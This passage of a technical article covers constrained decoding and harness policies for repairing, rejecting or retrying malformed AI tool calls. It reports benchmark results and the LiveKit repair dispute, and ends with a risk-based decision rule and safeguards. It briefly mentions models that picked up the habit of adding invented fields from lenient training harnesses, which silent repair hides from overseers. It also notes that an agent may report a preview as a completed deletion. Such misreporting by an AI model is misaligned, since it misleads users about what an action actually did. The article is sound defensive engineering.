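| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
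| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

In Korean, the stop rule made the smallest model much worse at declining, and the grammar then undid almost all of that damage. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore suggest that the constraint did nothing.

The grammar mostly made answers readable. Compared with the stopped condition, it turned 698 wrong responses into correct refusals, and 545 of those responses had previously contained no readable answer. None of the 698 was a sound refusal that the scoring rules had rejected, so the grammar was not recovering correct decisions that the model had already expressed in an awkward form.

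When a tool was needed, the constraint helped in all six cases. For the 4B model, however, about 50 points of the large gains came from the stop rule alone. Lee marked a reply as wrong if it named two or more tools, and the free replies had room for explanations that could mention several. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from shorter answers that the scoring program could read.

For the 0.6B model in English, the constraint raises overall accuracy only if fewer than about 37% of requests need no tool. Even then, it may not be worthwhile, because an unnecessary call may do more harm than a missed one. For example, an agent that wrongly declines to delete files can delete them later, but it may not be able to recover files it wrongly deletes.

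Not every small model shows this loss. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that restricting the choice to listed tools and "None" cut correct refusals from 83.6% to 60.9% for Qwen2.5-3B, but raised them from 43.6% to 72.3% for Llama3.2-3B and from 53.5% to 66.2% for Llama3.1-8B. These comparisons had no separate stop condition, so they can't show how much of each change came from the restricted choice.

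### How much do constraints improve tool calls?

Constraints help most when a model often gets the format wrong. The same study by Lee, Song and colleagues includes RoTBench, a benchmark in which the model writes a tool's name and its arguments. Constrained decoding raised correct tool selection from 49.5% to 78.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 12.4% to 65.7% for Qwen2.5-3B.

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) reports similar gains for code that calls web services. On artificial tasks, every model improved, and the average rate of correct complete calls roughly tripled. On tasks from real projects, however, 6 of 23 models did worse with constraints when writing the whole call, and 3 of 23 when writing only the arguments.

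If the format is already right, there may be nothing to gain. Verma ran three models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard with and without an enforced schema:

| Model | Valid format, free | Valid format, enforced | Correct call, free | Correct call, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |

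For the first two models, enforcement changed accuracy by 0.0 points, and almost half of their perfectly formatted calls were wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the share of valid calls rose by 15.5 points, but the share of correct calls rose by only 5.5 points. By these figures, the share of calls that were valid but wrong rose from 32.5% to 42.5%.

Llama-3.1-8B is also the model that lost 25.3 points in Verma's mathematics test, so a single figure for how much constrained decoding lowers performance would be misleading even for one model. The loss can be large when the model has to work something out and zero when it would have written the same call anyway.

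The benchmark also includes requests that no available tool can serve. Mistral-7B declined only 46% of them and Llama-3.1-8B declined 79%, a difference that format validity did not reveal. The two models were almost equally accurate when a tool did apply.

A schema can't catch some mistakes because they concern the task as a whole. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) gave five models of 0.6B to 4B parameters 14 tasks, one of which required a web search and then an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, with or without constraints. The schema required at least one call, so the incomplete answer was valid. Under constraints, Llama-3.2-1B wrote both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the score measured whether each argument was present, not whether the email was usable.

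Constraints helped in most of Chavan's other results. Two models wrote prices on a receipt as strings such as "$4.98", and enforcing a number type corrected every one. Average accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B rose from 77% to 99% with one of the two engines. This model is smaller than the one that failed Ray's calendar test, so size alone doesn't determine whether a schema does harm.

### Do larger models have the same problem?

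The large losses in this section come from small models. Ray's models had at most 3B parameters, Lee's had at most 4B, and the Llama model in Verma's mathematics test had 8B. None of these results shows that strict mode halves the accuracy of a leading commercial model.

Newer commercial models seem much less sensitive to formats. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that enforcing JSON raised average accuracy by 1.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 4.3 points for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.4 nano also performed well with JSON, but its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points when the decoder enforced XML. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a sentence about solving the problem, instead of a solution. The researchers suspect that its training for structured output focused on JSON. All three models are the smaller, cheaper ones in their families, and the questions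 did not involve tools.

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a larger commercial model. They asked models to extract facts from 115 meeting transcripts, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the provider also enforcing it.

| Model | Correct values, schema in the prompt | Correct values, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
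| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Enforcement made little difference, and most values were wrong with or without it. Oddly, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that fitted the schema fell from 86.9% to 80.8% when the provider enforced it. The paper doesn't explain why, but the researchers limited replies to 2,048 tokens, so truncation is one possible cause.

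Models did better on shorter written sources, but validity remained a poor guide to correctness. Across 21 models, 17% to 31% of the extracted values were wrong. GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.97% of the time on these sources and got 82.5% of the values right. In one meeting transcript, a product's target age was "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35". An agent could pass that value to an advertising tool without any component detecting the error.

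The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat because it required an exact match, counting "United States" as wrong where the reference answer was "American". The researchers also switched off reasoning wherever they could, and their company has a model in the ranking. More importantly, extracting facts from a document differs from deciding which action to take.

No published test appears to compare tool calls by current frontier models with strict mode on and off. Ray's paper includes the schema and the checking program for the calendar task, so running that task on a current frontier model would take little work.

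## When should a harness repair a call, reject it or ask again?

A harness that receives a malformed call can repair it and run the result, or reject it and return an error so the model can try again. Before a risky action, it can also ask the user. A repaired call can pass schema validation and still be wrong. The developer has to weigh the chance of running the wrong action against the delay and possible failure of another attempt.

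### The LiveKit dispute

LiveKit Agents, an open-source framework for voice agents, used to parse tool arguments strictly, so a call that arrived incomplete failed. In early 2026, the developer giulio-leone proposed repairing such calls instead, in *fix: recover from truncated JSON in tool call arguments*. According to the proposal, truncation affected about 10% of tool calls for some users, particularly with GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. One real call contained a success flag and a written reason, and was cut off partway through the reason. The new code would close any open string, bracket or brace, log a warning and run the tool.

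Another user, rajveerappan, asked whether this would send incorrect arguments to the tools. The text `{"arr": [{"a": 1` might be the start of an object that also contains a value for b, but the tool would receive only a. The user argued that if the harness has to ask the model again anyway, it might as well do so as soon as it detects invalid JSON.

giulio-leone agreed that a repair could change the meaning of a call and offered to switch to retries, but then defended repair as the better default:

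- Without repair, the call fails completely and the user gets nothing.
- A second attempt may also be incomplete, especially under a token limit, and it adds delay and cost.
- Pydantic checks the repaired arguments against the function's types before the tool runs, so a missing required argument still causes an error.
- The warning in the log lets developers see how often repairs happen.

The first argument assumes that a parse error ends the attempt, but a harness can return the error to the model. The second is stronger, because a model that runs out of tokens while writing a long file will probably run out again unless the harness raises the limit or asks for a shorter call. The proposal gives no data for its figure of 10% of calls being truncated, but if that figure is right, a harness that repairs those calls would be guessing how one call in ten was supposed to end.

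LiveKit has since adopted a different form of repair. As of June 2026, its published source code tries a strict parse first, then passes malformed arguments to json_repair. If json_repair can't recover anything, or if the result doesn't fit the function's types, the framework returns an error to the model. According to comments in the code, many of the failures come from stray formatting markers that leak into the arguments, mostly with smaller and open-weight models. Removing such a marker usually leaves one plausible reading. But the parsing function receives only the argument text, so it treats a call that was cut off the same way as a call with a stray marker.

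Before validation, the framework also replaces the model's original text in the conversation history with the repaired JSON, so that the history contains valid JSON even if validation fails. If the repaired call runs, the tool's result doesn't include any notice of the repair. The history then presents the repaired arguments as the model's own output, and only the developer's log records the change.

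### Can type checks catch a wrong repair?

We can test the third argument for repair on the truncated call from an earlier section, `{"path": "/data/build`. The complete call would have listed old files in a cache folder. After repair, the path is present and is a string, so the call passes Pydantic's checks and the tool deletes every file in the parent folder.

If older_than_days and dry_run were required and had no defaults, the same repair would fail validation, because both would be missing. Type checks therefore catch truncation when a required argument comes after the cut. When the cut falls inside the last required value, the result depends on that value's type:

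| Last value | After truncation | Does a type check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| true | tru | Yes, unless the repair layer drops the fragment and a default replaces it |
| "archive", from a list of permitted values | "arch" | Yes, unless "arch" is also permitted |
| "2026-01-05", as a date | "2026-01" | Yes |
| 30 | 3 | No, unless the schema has a minimum above 3 |
| "/data/build/cache" | "/data/build" | No |
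| ["a.log", "b.log"] | ["a.log"] | No |

A truncated string is still a string, so no type check can detect that a path, a message or the contents of a file have been cut short. giulio-leone's comment describes repair as useful mainly when the cut falls inside the final value, "like a string being cut off", which is where type checks give the least protection.

The harness can catch more errors by checking a call against the outside world, for example by testing whether a path exists, but that test would accept /data/build because it does exist. In the call with the success flag, the shortened reason hardly matters, because the flag arrived in full and the reason was only an explanation. If the text of an email were cut the same way, though, a customer would receive half a message.

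### Should a harness drop fields it doesn't know?

The edits that Pi rejected for their extra fields raise a different problem, because they were correct and complete. In July 2026, Ronacher found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 added invented fields such as requireUnique, matchCase, notes and oldText2 to their edits, while older Claude models did not.

A fresh request to edit a file did not reproduce the problem, but continuing one user's session made Opus 4.8 fail about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate, and strict mode eliminated the failures in Ronacher's tests.

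Ronacher thinks Anthropic's newer models add useless fields to edit calls because Anthropic probably trained them in Claude Code or something similar. Claude Code accepts alternative argument names, converts types, repairs broken characters and filters out unknown fields. If a model adds a useless field during training in such a harness, the edit still succeeds and the model still gets its reward, so training does little to discourage the habit.

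Ronacher also guesses that the extra fields appear at the end of an edit because the model has learned that an edit can end with one more field. Claude Code's edit tool takes an old string, a new string and an optional flag. Pi's tool takes a list of edits, each with only an old and a new text. Pi's schema has no name for a third field, so the model may make one up.

This explanation fits the evidence, including the absence of the problem in the OpenAI Codex models Ronacher tested. But the evidence is indirect because Anthropic's training environments are private, and Ronacher calls the explanation a hypothesis. The tests also relied on one user's transcripts, so 20% isn't a general failure rate.

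If Pi had dropped the invented fields, the edits Ronacher inspected would have run correctly without a retry. That is a good argument for leniency, since a developer can't retrain Claude and pays for every rejected call. But if Ronacher is right about the cause, dropping the fields also helps hide the habit from the people who could correct it. Thomson and Schinazi warned of the same problem with lenient protocols.

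A field's value gives some indication of whether it is safe to drop. In one of Ronacher's examples, `oldText2` and `newText2` were both empty strings, so dropping them loses nothing. If `newText2` had contained text, it might have been meant as a second edit. `requireUnique: true` looks like an instruction to make the edit only if the old text occurs once. If a tool replaces every match, dropping that field could cause unintended changes to other lines.

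A harness could therefore drop an unknown field when its value is empty, and otherwise return an error that names the field. Alternatively, it could run the edit and add a note such as "ignored unknown field notes" to the result, which adds a few tokens but doesn't require another attempt. For a deletion, it should return the error before running the call, since a note that the tool ignored dryRun would arrive after the files were gone.

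Some research systems drop unknown fields in every case. The system in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) checks each call before running it, partly to keep error messages from cluttering the model's context. It drops unknown top-level fields and runs the tool without them if the rest of the call is valid. If it rejects the call for another reason, it lists the dropped fields in its error report. A deletion with a misspelled dryRun field would pass this check and run without the dry-run setting.

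Strict mode, which uses constrained decoding, avoids the question. Ronacher used to be more sceptical of constrained decoding because it can lower quality, but says this bug changed that view considerably. Claude Code doesn't use strict mode, presumably because of Anthropic's limits on schema complexity.

### How well does asking again work?

The case for rejecting a call depends on whether the model can then write a valid one. In *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) tested this on 9,558 real-world schemas collected by Geng and colleagues. They let a model write JSON without constraints, checked the result with a validator and allowed up to five retries. After a failure, the model either started again from scratch or retried with the validation errors, depending on the version of the test.

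| Model and method | Valid on the first attempt | Valid in the end | Time per schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, provider's constrained output | 50.2% | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano, retry from scratch | 86% | 94% | 4.1 s |
| GPT-5 nano, retry with errors | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, provider's constrained output | 77.9% | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retry from scratch | 91% | 97% | 3.2 s |
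| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retry with errors | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

The abstract of *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports that its method produced valid output for 95% of schemas, compared with as little as 50% for popular constrained decoders, and typically added one to three seconds per schema. Because the output only had to be valid, a retry that produced a well-formed but wrong value would count as a success.

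Most of the gap existed before any retries. The models got 86% and 91% right on the first attempt, whereas constrained decoding often failed because the software didn't support the whole schema. Tool schemas are usually simpler. On the benchmark's function schemas, constrained output was valid about 97% of the time with both models, and retries raised that to between 98% and 99%. A developer with ordinary tools can expect a much smaller benefit than in the headline figures.

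Returning the errors helped most with the hardest schemas, where it added about 4 to 6 percentage points over starting again. It made almost no difference on the simpler ones.

#### What the error should contain

An error message has to give the model something it can use. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested this with 50 small text-adventure games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, a program checked it, and the model had four attempts to win. When a command was invalid, the researchers varied what the model learned about it:

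| Feedback after an invalid command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 28% solved | 16% solved |
| The position and text of the invalid command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

The list of valid commands produced nearly all of the improvement, and it worked about as well in prose as in labelled fields. More attempts didn't make up for a vague message. With only the original error, raising the limit from four attempts to eight solved no additional games in a subset of 15. These are small models playing a game, and a stronger model might find the right command from the tool's description alone. Still, a harness usually has the schema at hand, so it can list the valid argument names at almost no cost. For the misspelled preview,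 the error could read (constructed):

```text
delete_files did not run. Unknown argument: dryRun.
Valid arguments: path, older_than_days, dry_run.
```

When a call is truncated, the error should give the output limit as the cause and suggest a shorter call, since the model's arguments may have been correct up to the cutoff. Yang and colleagues replayed shell commands and showed that an error that points to the wrong cause can make an agent change text that was already right.

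#### When the model doesn't correct itself

Some models repeat the same mistake even after receiving an error. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of compressed models, includes a run in which an agent called a tool that was available only to the user. The agent received an error that the tool did not exist, but it made the identical call ten times in a row until it reached its error limit. In a second run of the same task, a validator stopped such calls before they reached the environment and asked for a corrected version, and the agent completed the task. This is only one pair of runs, but it shows why a harness needs a retry limit and a plan for when it reaches that limit.

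Where an error appears in the conversation can also affect whether a model recovers from it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When a temporary fault left an error in the tool's result, the model should have repeated the call, but five of six models did so in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then kept the failed call in the history and added a new user message with the error and a sentence of guidance. On a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, this raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for the 7–8B models and 10.5 points for the 32–70B models. On another benchmark, it made no measurable difference.

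Removing the failed call from the history gave the Llama models severe trouble stopping when an error couldn't be fixed. Developers have little evidence to guide such choices. Several agent frameworks ship code for handling tool errors, such as a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of this code.

#### Has the tool already run?

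A retry is safe only if the first call had no effect. The harness can be sure of this when it rejects a call before running it. When a tool times out, it may have finished the action and failed only to return the reply, so a retry could send a second email or make a second payment. In experiments with failures of this kind, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that an agent that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded. This happened less often when the agent checked the state of the system first.

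This favours strict parsing at the start, before any tool runs. If a malformed call gets through and fails halfway, asking again takes more work, because the agent first has to find out what the tool has already done. The harness should also tell the model when nothing ran, as in the constructed error message above.

### A decision rule

These considerations fit into one comparison. A harness should repair a call only when the chance of a wrong repair, multiplied by the harm it would do, is below the cost of asking again:

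*p* × *H* < *c* + *q* × *L*

Here *p* is the probability that the repaired call performs a different action from the one the model was writing, and *H* is the harm if it does. The penalty for another attempt is *c*, the probability that it also fails is *q*, and the loss if the agent never gets a valid call is *L*.

The following numbers are illustrative. Another attempt takes 0.1 minutes of someone's time and has a 10% chance of failing, and a failure loses the user 2 minutes. Asking again therefore takes an average of 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3 minutes.

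Suppose a search query has lost its last word. The repair is wrong 20% of the time, and a wrong search wastes half a minute, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 minutes. That is less than 0.3 minutes, so the harness should repair the call.

Suppose a delete call is missing the end of its path. To favour repair, assume that the repaired path is wrong only 2% of the time. Restoring the files from a backup takes four hours, or 240 minutes. The expected harm is 0.02 × 240 = 4.8 minutes, which is 16 times as long as asking again takes.

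| Call | Chance of a wrong repair | Harm if wrong | Expected harm | Cost of asking again | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, truncated query | 20% | 0.5 min | 0.1 min | 0.3 min | Repair |
| Deletion, truncated path | 2% | 240 min | 4.8 min | 0.3 min | Ask again |
| Deletion, truncated path, 90% of retries fail | 2% | 240 min | 4.8 min | 1.9 min | Ask again |
| Deletion, extra comma at the end | 0.01% | 240 min | 0.024 min | 0.3 min | Repair |

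One argument in the LiveKit dispute was that retries may fail too. In the third row, asking again still does less expected harm than the repair even if nine out of ten retries fail. The harness would usually end up deleting nothing, and the user would lose two minutes.

In the last row, the call is complete and has one plausible reading, so the harness can repair it even though the tool is dangerous. The 0.01% must include bugs in the repair code, such as the one in AtomCode that removed a comma from inside a search pattern. With these numbers, repairing a deletion makes sense only if fewer than 1 in 800 repairs are wrong (0.3 / 240), while the limit for the search is 60%.

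No field study has measured how often repairs are wrong, so a developer has to estimate *p* from the type of fault. For a truncated string, nothing in the text supports an estimate as low as 1 in 800. Estimates of harm are also rough, because the same tool can delete a temporary file or a customer's only copy of a contract. If no backup exists, the harm could far exceed 240 minutes.

The comparison leaves out the possibility that the second attempt is valid but wrong. If that happens with probability *r*, the expected loss from asking again rises by *r* × *H*. This matters most when the original call was nearly perfect. If a model has to rewrite a correct 300-line file because the call had one extra comma, it could introduce a mistake on any of those lines.

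*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller trained to make similar choices. At each turn, it decides whether an agent should act, gather more evidence, ask the user or hand the task to a person. To learn what each choice leads to, the researchers copied the environment at a decision point, tried every permitted option and let the agent continue from there. They show that trying each option only once can rank them wrongly, because the agent's later steps vary by chance. A harness developer could test repairs the same way, but would need many runs to detect an error rate of 1 in 800.

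### Different rules for different tools

A simpler approach is to sort tools by risk in advance. Codebuff, a coding agent, repairs malformed calls to discovery tools, which only look for information, and rejects risky writes. This approximates the decision rule reasonably well, because the harm from a wrong repair differs far more between a search and an overwritten file than between two searches. The harness also doesn't have to estimate probabilities while the agent is working.

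Sorting by tool ignores the type of fault. A complete file write with one extra comma is safe to repair, and rejecting it makes the model write the whole file again. A search can also do harm later. Suppose an agent searches for uses of a function named load_config_v2 before deleting it, and the query loses its ending in a way that makes it match nothing. The agent may conclude that nothing uses the function and write a valid call to delete it.

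In another coding agent, if a call to write a file is truncated, the harness saves the part that arrived and tells the model to continue with a follow-up call instead of rewriting the whole file. If a shell command is truncated, the harness refuses to run it and returns an error that mentions the token limit. The model can easily complete a partial file given the point where it stops, but a truncated shell command may do something different from the full one, such as deleting files of any age because the part limiting the deletion to old files is missing.

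That policy is better than a rule against repairing writes, because it avoids wasting a long output and keeps the model informed. It is still risky when another program reads the file immediately. For example, a web server that automatically reloads its settings would load an incomplete file before the agent could finish it.

### Safeguards and their gaps

The most useful safeguard is to refuse to run incomplete calls. The harness should check why generation stopped, wait until the whole call has arrived and parse it strictly. If the provider marks the response as truncated, the harness should return an error even if the last call parses. Repair functions often don't receive the information these checks need, so the harness has to run the checks before any repair. The checks don't help if the model finishes a call with a wrong value, or if the provider's software has already closed the broken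 JSON. LiveKit's *Your model isn't bad at tool calling* says that its hosted service corrects schema problems before the call reaches the harness. Such corrections save developers trouble, but they can remove the evidence that a call was damaged.

Arguments that determine how much an action affects, such as older_than_days and dry_run, should be required and have no default, so that validation fails if a misspelling or truncation removes one. The schema should still let the model mark a value as unknown, because otherwise the model may invent one. Validation can still miss damage within a required argument's value, as the shortened path shows.

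Where a default is necessary, it should be cautious, such as previewing a deletion instead of carrying it out. The agent may still report the preview as a finished deletion, so the tool's result should state what the tool did, for example "Listed 214 files; deleted none".

Logs should contain both the raw call and the one that ran, along with every change between them. A useful record might look like this (constructed):

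```json
{"raw": "{\"path\": \"/srv/app/logs\", \"older_than_days\": \"30\",}",
 "executed": {"path": "/srv/app/logs", "older_than_days": 30, "dry_run": false},
 "changes": ["removed trailing comma",
             "converted older_than_days from string to integer",
             "used default for dry_run"]}
```

A developer can tell from this record that the model never wrote a value for dry_run. LiveKit's warning contains only part of this information. It includes the repaired arguments but only the first 500 characters of the raw text, so for a long truncated call it leaves out the place where the text broke off. LiveKit also logs the warning before validation, so it doesn't include later conversions or defaults. Storing complete calls creates a security and privacy risk, because arguments can contain passwords or customers' personal data. And a log only helps someone find a wrong action after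 it has happened.

The harness should also tell the model when it repairs a call. A short note in the result can describe the change and give the arguments that ran, so that the model can compare them with the task. The change is then no longer silent by the definition used here. Replacing the call in the conversation history, as LiveKit does, isn't enough, because nothing marks the new text as a repair. Even with a note, the model may overlook the change, and noticing it won't restore files the tool has already deleted.

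Before running a risky action, the harness can show the model the repaired call and ask for confirmation or a correction. If the repair was right, the model doesn't need to write a long call again. No published experiment appears to have tested how often models notice a wrong repair when asked, and some may agree with whatever the harness proposes.

A person should confirm any irreversible call before it runs. The confirmation prompt should show the final arguments after all repairs and conversions, as the parse-once design requires, and mark any that the model didn't write. A plain sentence such as "Delete every file in /data/build, of any age" is much easier to judge than a block of JSON. But the person may not know which folder the agent was supposed to clean, and someone who approves dozens of such requests a day will probably stop reading them closely. With a voice agent, the user also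 has to judge the arguments by ear.

Making the action reversible is often better. For example, a deletion tool can move files to a holding folder and empty it a week later. If someone notices a wrong deletion within that week, fixing it takes a few minutes instead of four hours.
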